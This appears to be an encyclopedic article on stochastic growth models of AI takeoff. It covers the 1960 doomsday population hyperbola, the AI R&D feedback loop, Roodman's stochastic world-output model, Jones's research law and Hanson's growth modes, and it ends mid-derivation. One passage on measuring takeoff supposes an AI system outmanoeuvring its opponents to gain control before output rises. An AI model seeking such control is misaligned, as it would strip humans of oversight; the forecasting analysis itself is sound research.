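# Stochastic Growth Models of AI Takeoff

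## What a takeoff model describes

A stochastic growth model of AI takeoff describes mathematically how quickly artificial intelligence, or the economy that uses it, could grow if each advance helps produce the next. "Stochastic" means that the model includes chance, so it gives many possible growth curves from the same starting point, where an ordinary growth model gives only one. It also gives the probability of each range of outcomes. Researchers use these models to study how soon, and how suddenly, AI might move from one level of ability to a much higher one. The underlying mathematics is older than the question about AI, and its most famous forecast was about the size of the world's population.

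### The population forecast for November 2026

In 1960, three members of the University of Illinois electrical engineering department published a date on which the human population would become infinite. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their formula sets the population equal to a constant divided by (very nearly) the number of years left until a certain date, so the population grows without limit as that date approaches. The best fit put the date at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and the curve typically differed from the data by about 7%. The paper's title gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026. According to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed by Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the date was also von Foerster's birthday, and a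 joke.

To explain the curve, von Foerster and colleagues proposed that a larger human population may grow faster than a smaller one, because people communicate and can therefore form coalitions against a hostile environment. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, by contrast, multiply more slowly as the bottle fills, because they compete for what is in it. The researchers also estimated that, with the population evidence of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

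World population growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963, three years after the paper was published, and had fallen to 0.9% by 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*. The formula still stayed close to the real population for some time. It gives 4.7 billion for 1987, the year the population passed 5 billion, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The error then grew quickly. The formula gives 37 billion people for the start of 2022, the year the real population reached 8 billion. UN projections compiled in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) put the population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, growing at 0.83% a year, so about 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted Friday. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

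Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a little unfair to the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just above two children. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who discussed the work with von Foerster, reads it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data will mislead anyone forecasting a system that can adapt and regulate itself.

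The margin of 5.5 years measures how precisely the 24 estimates determine the curve, assuming that the population follows it. It doesn't account for the chance that the population would depart from the curve, as it did. The population is growing at 0.83% a year, and slowing, so it is not heading toward infinity, even though the margin extends to the spring of 2032.

### Doubling times and explosions

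Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same, so every doubling takes equally long. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises, and doublings then tend to come faster and faster. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted hyperbolic growth, a kind of superexponential growth in which each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. In their 1960 formula, that fraction is about one half, because each doubling takes about half of the remaining time.

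The table gives invented examples, each starting with a doubling that takes ten years. In the middle row, the second doubling takes 10/2 years, the third 10/3, the fourth 10/4, and so on.

| Growth (times in years) | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for 10 doublings | Total for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
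| Superexponential, without explosion | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 | 29.3 | no limit |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 19.98 | 20 |

Only the hyperbolic example goes through infinitely many doublings by a fixed date. When a quantity in a model reaches infinity at a finite time, the model has an explosion (mathematicians also call this a singularity), and the date is its explosion time. Growth can be faster than exponential without exploding, as in the middle row, although people often assume otherwise. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, using growth laws under which the number of doublings grows exponentially. Such growth outpaces every ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity. The first two doublings in the middle and hyperbolic rows are identical, so someone watching the early years would have trouble telling which of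 the two was under way.

People can use a model that contains an explosion without believing that any quantity becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. He treats the date of the explosion as physicists treat a singularity in their equations, as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over earlier. The model can still be useful up to that point. In the hyperbolic row, the quantity has doubled ten times, a thousandfold increase, about a week before the 20 years are up, so a model that failed only in that last week would still have been right about nearly everything that mattered.

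How well a hyperbola describes population history depends on the period. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examined the 1960 claim using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was exponential and very slow at first, gradually became superexponential, and was hyperbolic only from about 1700. If that hyperbolic growth continued, the population would become infinite in 2030.

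### The feedback loop in AI research

Population growth could speed itself up because more people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that falling population growth broke this loop, and that AI could repair it by turning money into researchers. A company that wanted more research would buy computers and run more copies of a capable system, without waiting for a larger generation to grow up.

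The idea of machines that improve machines goes back at least to I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all intellectual activities could therefore design an even better machine, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this process as a two-step loop. AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which in effect enlarges the research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Software matters most here because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, while better chips need new factories and supply chains.

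Older technologies have also helped improve themselves, as when better chips run better chip-design software. According to Chan and colleagues, AI may differ in how much of the research it takes over, because every software advance then speeds up a larger share of the work. They estimate that with research fully automated, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

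Part of the loop is already running. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) considers the loop strong enough to sustain itself if progress accelerates even when the supply of computing power and the number of human researchers stop growing. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. Diminishing returns, scarce computing power and long training runs all slow progress.

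"Takeoff" usually means the period of rapid change that might follow. Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to pass from one stated level of capability or effect to a much higher one. The term means very little unless both levels are stated. In the table above, going from the starting level to 32 times that level takes 50 years under exponential growth, about 23 years in the middle row and just over 19 years under hyperbolic growth. The next 32-fold increase takes 50 years, six and a half years and seven months, respectively. Two forecasters could agree about the first increase and disagree widely about the second, which is usually the one people have in mind when they argue about fast and slow takeoffs.

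### One start, many histories

A single growth curve leaves out luck, which matters more when growth is superexponential. Under exponential growth, a lucky 10% gain leaves a system 10% ahead permanently. Under superexponential growth, the gain also raises the growth rate, so the lead keeps widening. With a hyperbola like the one from 1960, if the explosion is 20 years away, a 10% gain brings it almost two years closer. Bad luck delays it in the same way. Forecasting a single date amounts to assuming that these gains and losses cancel out.

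Stochastic models include random shocks to growth. David Roodman built one for the world economy while at the funder Open Philanthropy, and presented it in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). His model adds up three components. The superexponential component raises percentage growth as the economy gets bigger, because a bigger economy has more capacity to innovate. The constant-rate component adds or removes a fixed percentage whatever the size of the economy, as when buildings and machines wear out. The third component is random shocks. In Roodman's example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, along with everything that depended on it.

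A computer can run such a model repeatedly from the same starting point, drawing new shocks each time. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a companion essay, plots twenty of these simulated histories, all with the same constants and all starting from the world economy of 10,000 BCE. The economy exploded by 3000 BCE in one history and still had not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

Ten thousand histories are too many to draw as separate lines on a graph, as can be done with twenty, so Roodman drew quantiles for the larger runs. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the outcomes falls. Five percent of the histories lie below the 5% quantile, and half lie below the 50% quantile, which is the median. The median is more useful here than the average because a history that has exploded counts as infinite. If even a few histories have exploded by some date, the average size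 on that date is infinite, but the median stays finite until half of them have exploded.

In that larger exercise, Roodman also varied the model's constants from run to run, since nobody knows them exactly. The spread of outcomes therefore combines path noise, the randomness that would remain even if the constants were known, with parameter uncertainty, which is ignorance of the constants. Roodman notes that the spread leaves out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. The 1960 forecast failed because its model had the wrong structure, and adding random shocks to a model does not remove that risk.

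In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how much path noise alone can change the timing of an AI takeoff. They took a smooth growth law like the one Chan and colleagues use, with constants under which it explodes after 16.65 months, and replaced the smooth progress with separate improvements arriving at random times. When each improvement raises capability by 1%, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the explosion time are 15.5 and 17.9 months. When each improvement doubles capability, they are 9.7 and 31.9 months. Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations, and nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement. The 16.65-month figure alone doesn't show how widely the explosion time could vary.

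Distributions of this kind often have fat tails, in which the probability of an extreme value falls only as a power of its size, far more slowly than under a bell curve. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an explosion takes more than ten years to arrive. If the chance of a longer wait is inversely proportional to its length, the chance of waiting more than a century is still one in a hundred. With an exponential tail, which is thin, it would be one in ten billion. Li and colleagues find a fat tail when the strength of the feedback is uncertain and may lie close to the point where explosions stop happening. The average wait is then infinite, even though every history in the calculation eventually explodes. Fat tails can also appear in the size of the system on a given date, where the extreme cases are the histories in which growth took off early.

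To build a takeoff model, a modeller first chooses a quantity to measure, such as world output or the efficiency of AI software, and a law for how it grows. The modeller then adds random shocks and uses mathematics or simulation to turn one starting point into a distribution of outcomes. The next step is to fit the constants to historical data, or calibrate them from other evidence where the history is too short, and to impose the delays and physical limits that keep real growth from reaching infinity. The resulting forecast is the probability that AI gets from one stated level to another within a given time.

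## Choosing the quantity and the growth law

Whether a takeoff looks fast or slow can depend on which quantity is modeled. Suppose a company's AI software became a thousand times more efficient in a year while farms, factories and hospitals carried on much as before. A model of software efficiency would show explosive growth, but a model of world output would show almost none. The quantity also narrows the choice of growth law, because the law has to describe how that quantity contributes to its own growth.

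### What to measure

World output has the longest record. Roodman's series for gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, runs from 1 million BCE to 2019. The earliest entries are rough population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a person. Output suits a single-variable model because people reinvest part of what they produce in machines, schooling and research, which let them produce more.

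Roodman considers population less suited to such a model because population growth depends on the economy, which a model of population alone leaves out. For most of history this hardly mattered, because better technology mainly supported more people at about the same standard of living, so population and output rose together. But wealth has outgrown population in the last century or two, as the economist Robin Hanson (1998) notes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, so population is no longer a good guide to what people can do.

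Forecasters often define takeoff speed by output too. On one common definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. The main objection is that output lags behind technology. Companies can take years to put a technology to use, and growth may dip while they reorganise around it, as they had to for the steam engine and the electric dynamo. Many people who study AI risk care most about the point after which humans can do little to change how AI turns out. An AI system might bring about that point by outmanoeuvring its opponents, which could take less time than raising output and require different abilities. European empires are a partial precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850.

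Output can also make takeoff look faster or slower than it is. If AI improves visibly for years but robots and self-driving cars are slow to reach the market, output growth could jump from 3% a year to 300% with no period near 30%. Conversely, a single system that costs $10,000 an hour to run could gain control quickly but remain too expensive to change the economy much, so output would rise gradually, as in a slow takeoff. Defenders of output reply that AI products have much shorter development cycles than older technologies, so each generation could affect the economy before a much better one exists. Whether that happens depends on the lag between invention and use, which a model of output alone omits.

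The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes the pace of physical technology as another measure in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*. Her baseline is the average rate of progress over roughly the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace each calendar year would bring. On the fast view, AI first improves its own software for some months while physical technology changes little, and then delivers centuries of progress within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs automated factories as well as automated research, so the change takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk of catastrophe expect no takeoff, and think AI will speed up research modestly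 or just keep it from stagnating.

Cotra's measure tracks the danger of a lead in AI more closely than output does. If a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on the others. But the measure is harder to model, because the modeler would have to decide how a year of progress in batteries compares with a year in spacecraft. On the fast view, it also rises late, after most of the software explosion is over.

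Models of the feedback loop in AI research therefore usually measure the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research work a given stock of chips can do with it. This avoids having to find a unit for intelligence. But Ord points out that the result isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion. He calls it a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers multiplies without any of them having to become cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI developers could work on intelligence as well.

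### Decay below the threshold, explosion above it

Without shocks, Roodman's law for world output is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) + δ·y

where y is output and dy/dt is the amount it grows per year. Dividing by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B + δ, which is easier to interpret. The constant-rate component, δ, is negative if productive things wear out or people lose knowledge. The other term is the superexponential component when B, the scale effect, is positive. With B at 0.5, for example, an economy four times as large gets twice as much growth from this term. With B at zero, the equation reduces to exponential growth at the rate s + δ. The 1960 population hyperbola is the case where B is very close to 1 and δ is zero.

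A change of variable makes the equation easy to solve. Let x = y^(−B). If B is positive, x gets smaller as output gets larger, and x reaches zero exactly when output reaches infinity. Differentiating x and substituting the growth law gives

dx/dt = −B·s − B·δ·x

The power has gone, and what remains is a linear equation. Write x₀ for the starting value of x, and x* for the value −s/δ, at which x stands still. The solution is

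x(t) = x* + (x₀ − x*)·e^(−B·δ·t)

When B is positive and δ is negative, the exponent −B·δ·t is positive, so the gap between x and x* widens exponentially. If x starts above x*, it rises forever and output decays towards zero. If x starts below x*, it falls to zero in a finite time and output explodes. In terms of output, the dividing line is a threshold of

(−δ/s)^(1/B)

At exactly that size, growth and decay cancel out, but the slightest disturbance tips the economy into one or the other. Above the threshold, the time until the explosion is ln(1 − x₀/x*)/(B·δ). For an economy far above it, this is very nearly 1/(B × the current growth rate).

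Roodman's fit to the full million years of data, with output in billions of 1990 dollars, gives s = 0.000149, B = 0.518 and δ = −0.0000395. The threshold is then (0.0000395/0.000149)^(1/0.518), or about 0.077. That is $77 million a year, roughly what 190,000 people would produce at subsistence level. The table shows the equation's results for Roodman's output estimates at seven dates, assuming no shocks afterwards.

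| Date | World output (billions of 1990 dollars) | Yearly growth under the equation | Wait until explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | 0.05 | −0.0008% | never |
| 300,000 BCE | 0.40 | 0.005% | 27,000 years |
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.015% | 11,400 years |
| 1 CE | 78.4 | 0.14% | 1,370 years |
| 1820 | 741 | 0.45% | 420 years |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 1.3% | 150 years |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 4.9% | 39 years |

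From the 2019 level, the explosion comes in about 2058. The world economy grew by 2.9% in 2019, well below the 4.9% in the table, so the equation already overestimated growth at its starting point.

The waits in the table also imply very different explosion dates. Applied in 1 CE, the equation would have predicted an explosion in the 1370s; applied in 1820, it would have predicted one in the 2240s. In the first row, output is below the threshold, so with these constants and no shocks, the human economy of a million years ago would have shrunk to nothing. By 300,000 BCE output was above the threshold and should have exploded within 27,000 years. Evidently real output has departed far from any single solution of the equation, which is a good reason to add shocks to it.

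The fitted value of δ is also odd, because it implies that the economy's productive capacity wears out at 0.004% a year, whereas buildings and machines wear out at a few percent a year. Roodman's explanation is that over very long periods the capacity that matters is ideas, which last.

### Why steady growth is rare

Many economists expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less. In the one-variable equation, a growing economy can keep a constant growth rate only if B is exactly zero. A real economy has several inputs, which might stabilize each other.

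Roodman builds on two earlier models that let the inputs vary more freely. In Ronald Lee's 1988 model, population and technology drive each other, and growth can keep accelerating without exploding. Michael Kremer reworked the model in 1993, usually assuming that income per person stays at subsistence level. Population then rises as fast as technology allows, and technology improves faster when there are more people, so the population's growth rate rises with its size. Growth is then hyperbolic again, and population explodes.

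Roodman's example has four inputs: technology, capital, population and human capital (people's education and skills). Doubling the last three raises output by a factor of about 1.9 rather than 2, because natural resources are fixed. Doubling all four raises output by a factor of 3.7. Each input grows through reinvested output and shrinks through wear, death or forgetting.

Growth in such an economy is steady only if every input grows at a constant rate, even though the inputs that determine those rates keep growing. This requires the effects that speed growth up to exactly cancel the effects that slow it down, and almost any change to the constants upsets the balance. Typically the growth rates either rise without limit or fall until only depreciation is left.

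Making ideas harder to find does not easily stabilize the model. In Roodman's example, an economy with no growth remains unstable unless each doubling of technology makes a dollar of research about 500 times less productive. He adapts a well-known estimate for the United States from 1930 to 2015 and gets a factor of about eight.

The four-input economy has a threshold too. Roodman simulated it twice, starting technology, capital and human capital at 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in the other, a 0.3% difference. The first economy stayed close to stagnation for millennia and then exploded around the year 1800, while the second sank into permanent poverty. The inputs either explode together or collapse together, and as an explosion approaches, each exploding input increasingly behaves as if it followed the one-variable equation. This partly justifies using a single equation late in the process,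 but less so for the long early stretch, when population growth kept cancelling out gains in income.

Standard growth theory avoids instability by leaving some inputs outside the feedback. In the Solow–Swan model of the 1950s, capital builds up through investment out of output, but technology and labour grow at fixed rates regardless of output. Capital on its own has diminishing returns, which corresponds to a negative B. With B and δ both negative, the threshold becomes a resting point, where new investment just replaces what wears out. The economy can then keep growing only because technology and labour do, at rates the modeller assumes.

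A good deal of evidence supports the assumption of steady growth. US output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman objects that no simple theory explains why. Population growth is the most natural candidate for an outside force that keeps the economy growing steadily, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and growth in output per person did not fall with it. Models in which every input responds to output explain the acceleration of the last ten thousand years more easily than the steady growth of the last two hundred.

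### The same law for AI research

Recent models of AI research start from a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ gives the returns to effort. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort is fixed and β is positive, growth slows as A rises.

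Full automation changes this because effort is no longer fixed. If AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays the same, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with k·A, where k is another constant, gives

dA/dt = c·k^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the superexponential part of Roodman's equation, with ε = λ − β in place of B. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^ε, so as A grows, the rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. If β is 1 and λ is 1.25, for example, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 19%, and efficiency explodes. If λ is 0.75 instead, each doubling cuts the growth rate by 16%, and the growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

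Researchers usually express the comparison as a returns ratio, r = λ/β, which makes ε equal to β(r − 1). Progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a constant percentage rate when r is exactly 1, and slows when r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates above 1 for three areas of AI research, with a lot of uncertainty. Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His r and the returns ratio both equal 1 at the boundary, but otherwise their values differ.

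When r is above 1, the explosion time is 1/(ε × the initial growth rate). In Li and colleagues' example, ε is 0.39 and the initial growth rate is 15.4% a month, so the explosion time is 16.65 months.

This law has no δ, since software does not wear out the way machines do, so there is no minimum size for explosive growth. If r is above 1, efficiency explodes from any starting level, and a lower start only delays it, but if r is below 1, efficiency never explodes, however high it starts. The outcome for AI software therefore depends only on two exponents, at least once research is fully automated, whereas the outcome for world output, given a positive B and a negative δ, depends on the size of the economy.

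Full automation is a strong assumption, and it lets a larger number of researchers make up for lower ability. Tadepalli objects that under Jones's law, some large enough number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. His alternative separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

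Tadepalli's model has two returns ratios, one for efficiency and one for capability, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow. The lower ratio determines the long-run pace. Research never becomes fully automated in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough.

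*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also separates the two quantities but links them differently. Better algorithms, together with the computing power used for training, produce more capable AI, which then helps to improve the algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the direct effect of existing algorithms on further progress, which is 1 − β in Jones's law, and the effect that works through capability add up to more than 1. If capability rises in proportion to A and replaces research effort, the second effect is λ, and the condition is again λ > β. The link from algorithms to capability could weaken, for instance if capability has a hard ceiling. Efficiency could then keep accelerating while capability did not, and a forecast based on efficiency would overstate how quickly AI was becoming more capable.

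### Growth in steps

In the laws above, the growth rate rises smoothly with size. Hanson proposed a rival model in which the economy grows at a constant rate for a long time, switches to a much faster constant rate, and stays there until the next switch. He calls these periods growth modes.

The simplest version adds several exponentials. All of them are present from the beginning, but the fast ones start tiny. For example, an economy might double every 900 years and contain a new sector, a thousandth of its size, that doubles every 15 years. After 50 years the new sector is only about 1% of the total. After 150 years it is nearly half, and from then on it largely determines the economy's growth rate.

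Hanson fitted this law to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He also tried a more flexible version that combines terms as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. Higher values make the switch more abrupt, and values near zero make it very gradual. The table comes from the May 2000 revision of his paper.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, flexible version | Largest term from |
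|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | (not needed) | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson prefers the flexible version, partly because he finds no natural meaning for the 58-year mode, which seems only to smooth the arrival of industry. In that version, a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. He suggests that farming arrived abruptly because it competed with hunting for land and labour. Industry and farming, by contrast, helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farms.

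The average error is 1.8% for the simple sum and 1.7% for the flexible version, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors the growth modes, because each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable constants and is therefore easier to fit to the data than a hyperbola, which has two or three.

Neither version includes a next growth mode, so the economy's doubling time would approach 15 years in the simple sum, or 6.3 years in the flexible version, and stay there. Hanson projects another mode by assuming that the next speed-up will be about as large as an earlier one. In the flexible version, growth was about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. He adds a third comparison from before human history, when the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years.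 If the next speed-up matched one of these three, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The simple sum gives a much wider range, from 0.05 years (under three weeks) to four years.

The date of the switch is even less certain. If each mode multiplies output by about as much as an earlier one did, the simple sum suggests a switch in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, and the flexible version suggests 1976, 1996 or 2072. Several of these dates had passed before Hanson wrote. He also tested both versions using only the data up to 1900. The simple sum then forecast 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the 37-fold increase in his data. The flexible version forecast a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put the switch to industry around 2060.

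Growth since then has not supported the version Hanson prefers, in which the economy should by now be moving towards a 6.3-year doubling time. In Roodman's series, output doubled about every 18 years on average between 1950 and 2000, and then took 19 years to double again. A smoothly accelerating law has the same problem. The simple sum, which settles at a constant rate, fits recent decades better, but its forecast relies on a handful of past switches, one of them between brain size and human output, which are very little evidence about the size of the next one.

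The two kinds of law imply different amounts of warning before a takeoff. Under the smooth law, the growth rate rises with output, so a takeoff should follow a long and visible acceleration. Under Hanson's, total output gives little sign of the new mode until that mode is already large. In his illustration, a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4% of its usual value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Any earlier sign would have to come from a small activity within the economy that was already growing at the new rate.

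Hanson suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why it takes so long to appear. He also mentions a version that includes luck, in which a larger economy gets more chances to discover the next mode. The switch would then tend to come around a certain size, but nobody could calculate its date in advance.

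## Adding continuous random shocks

Without shocks, whether world output explodes in Roodman's equation depends only on which side of the threshold it starts on. Shocks can push an economy across the threshold in either direction, and they lower its typical growth rate. In some models they rule out an explosion altogether. Whether they do depends mainly on how their size grows with the economy.

### Why an error term is not enough

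The simplest way to allow for chance is to fit a curve and let each observation differ from it by a random amount. This suits measurement errors but not events that change the population itself. Suppose a plague kills a tenth of the population. If the model treats the plague as an error around a fixed curve, it predicts that the next observation will be back on the curve. But when growth depends on population size, the loss also slows all later growth.

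Kremer's 1993 population study came closer by using each observation to predict growth up to the next one and attaching the error to the growth rate. Roodman objects that this is still inconsistent, since the method applies the same formula to gaps of any length. A formula that holds over five years can't also hold over ten, because the error in the first five years changes the population, which changes the growth rate in the next five. The method may also give thin tails to a process that has fat ones.

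To compare the precision of Kremer's method with his own, Roodman simulated histories with a known scale effect of 0.552 and estimated it using both. The estimates from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for Roodman's. The test favored Roodman's method because his own model had generated the histories, and he says that theory guaranteed the result. It still shows how much precision Kremer's method loses if Roodman's model is right.

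In a consistent model, the sum of twelve monthly shocks must have the same distribution as one yearly shock. The Wiener process, also called Brownian motion and written W, has this property. Its change over any period follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the period, and changes over separate periods are independent. Since the variances of independent changes add, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so it is only ten times as large over a century as over a year. The path of W is continuous, so representing a sudden breakthrough requires a model with jumps. The symbol dW stands for the change in W during an instant dt.

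### Shocks to constant-rate growth

The plain case is exponential growth with shocks, which mathematicians call geometric Brownian motion:

dY = g·Y·dt + σ·Y·dW

Here g is the average growth rate and σ, the volatility, sets the size of the shocks. If g is 3% and σ is 10%, growth falls between roughly −7% and 13% in about two years out of three.

A typical history grows more slowly than g. An economy that gains 10% and then loses 10% ends up at 99% of its original size, so two shocks that average zero have cost it 1%, or about 0.5% each. In general the loss is σ²/2 a year, as the solution shows:

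ln Y(t) = ln Y(0) + (g − σ²/2)·t + σ·W(t)

The logarithm of Y therefore follows a bell curve, so Y is lognormal. With the numbers above, output grows 20-fold on average over a century, but the median is only 12-fold because a few histories with unusually favorable shocks pull up the average. The 5% and 95% quantiles are 2.4-fold and 63-fold.

Nothing explodes here, because the growth rate does not depend on size.

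### Roodman's stochastic equation

Roodman adds shocks to his growth law as follows:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

The first two terms are the superexponential and constant-rate components from before. Dividing the third by Y gives percentage shocks of σ·Y^(B/2), which grow with the economy, but more slowly than the superexponential part of the growth rate. With B at 0.518, making the economy a thousand times as large multiplies the superexponential part of its growth rate by about 36 and its volatility by about six. Chance therefore matters less relative to growth as the economy expands.

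The shocks also represent factors that a one-variable equation omits. In Roodman's four-input model, a tiny difference in starting values determined whether the economy exploded or collapsed. Nobody could measure an ancient economy precisely enough to detect that difference, so treating it as random loses little.

Roodman chose the exponent 1 + B/2 because it makes the equation solvable. The shocks scale with Y^(1+B/2), the geometric mean of the powers in the two growth terms, Y and Y^(1+B). Almost any other exponent would prevent the substitution that follows. An explicit solution lets him calculate how likely each historical observation is without simulating it. It also guarantees that the equation has a unique solution, which the standard theorems don't guarantee for growth this steep.

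The drawback is that B has to describe the shocks as well as the growth. Roodman warns that this may make the model misjudge how random economic history has been. His fit to the full million years of data gives σ = 0.00327, which implies annual volatility of about 0.4% in 10,000 BCE and 6% in 2019. At such levels, world output should have shrunk in roughly a quarter of the years since 1950, but in his data it shrank only in 2009. The model uses a single constant for both ancient upheavals and modern business cycles, and it exaggerates the latter.

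### The substitution that solves it

The equation without shocks became linear after the substitution X = Y^(−B), and the same substitution works here. Ordinary calculus does not, however. A random change over a short time dt is about as large as the square root of dt, so its square is about as large as dt itself and can't be ignored. Itô's rule, the chain rule for such processes, keeps the squared term:

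dX = f′(Y)·dY + ½·f″(Y)·(dY)²

For f(Y) = Y^(−B), the derivatives are f′ = −B·Y^(−B−1) and f″ = B(B+1)·Y^(−B−2). In (dY)² only the square of the shock survives, with (dW)² replaced by dt, which leaves σ²·Y^(2+B)·dt. Putting these together gives

dX = (−B·δ·X − B·s + σ²·B(B+1)/2)·dt + σ·B·√X·dW

The minus sign in front of the last term has gone because a shock and its mirror image are equally likely.

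Apart from the shock itself, the only new term is σ²·B(B+1)/2. When B is positive, this term is positive and pushes X away from zero, the point where output is infinite. It arises because Y^(−B) is curved, so a loss of output raises X by more than an equal gain lowers it. If δ is zero, X falls at an average rate of B·s − σ²·B(B+1)/2 a year instead of B·s, so shocks lengthen the average wait for an explosion.

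With shorter names for the constants, the equation is

dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2a·X)·dW

where a = σ²·B²/2, b = −B·δ and c is the sum of the two constant terms. The mathematician William Feller solved it in 1951. Economists know it as the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model, a standard model of interest rates, in which b is negative and c positive, so that X keeps returning to a normal level. In Roodman's fits b is positive, and X tends to run away from its standstill value.

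### What happens at infinity

As X approaches zero, the shocks shrink to zero too, because their size depends on √X. At zero, only the constant c can move X. If c is negative or zero, X stays there (absorption). If c is positive but less than a, X may reach zero and bounce back (reflection). If c is at least a, it pushes X upward strongly enough that X never reaches zero.

When B is positive, X = 0 means infinite output. Under absorption, output explodes and stays infinite. Under reflection, output reaches infinity but immediately becomes finite again, so the probability that it is infinite at any given time is zero. When B is negative, X = 0 means zero output, so absorption would be a permanent collapse of civilization and reflection would be a recovery.

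In terms of the original constants, with B positive:

| Strength of the superexponential component | Constant c | Behaviour of output |
|---|---|---|
| s at most σ²/2 | a or more | never reaches infinity |
| s between σ²/2 and σ²(1+B)/2 | between 0 and a | can reach infinity; the modeller chooses absorption or reflection |
| s at least σ²(1+B)/2 | 0 or less | can reach infinity, and stays there if it does |

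In the middle row, the equation does not determine what happens at the boundary. Feller found that infinitely many solutions are possible there, including "sticky" ones in which X lingers at zero before escaping. Roodman's estimates for world output all fall in the bottom row, so this ambiguity does not affect them.

The dividing line at σ²/2 is easier to understand from the logarithm of output. Itô's rule gives

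d(ln Y) = ((s − σ²/2)·Y^B + δ)·dt + σ·Y^(B/2)·dW

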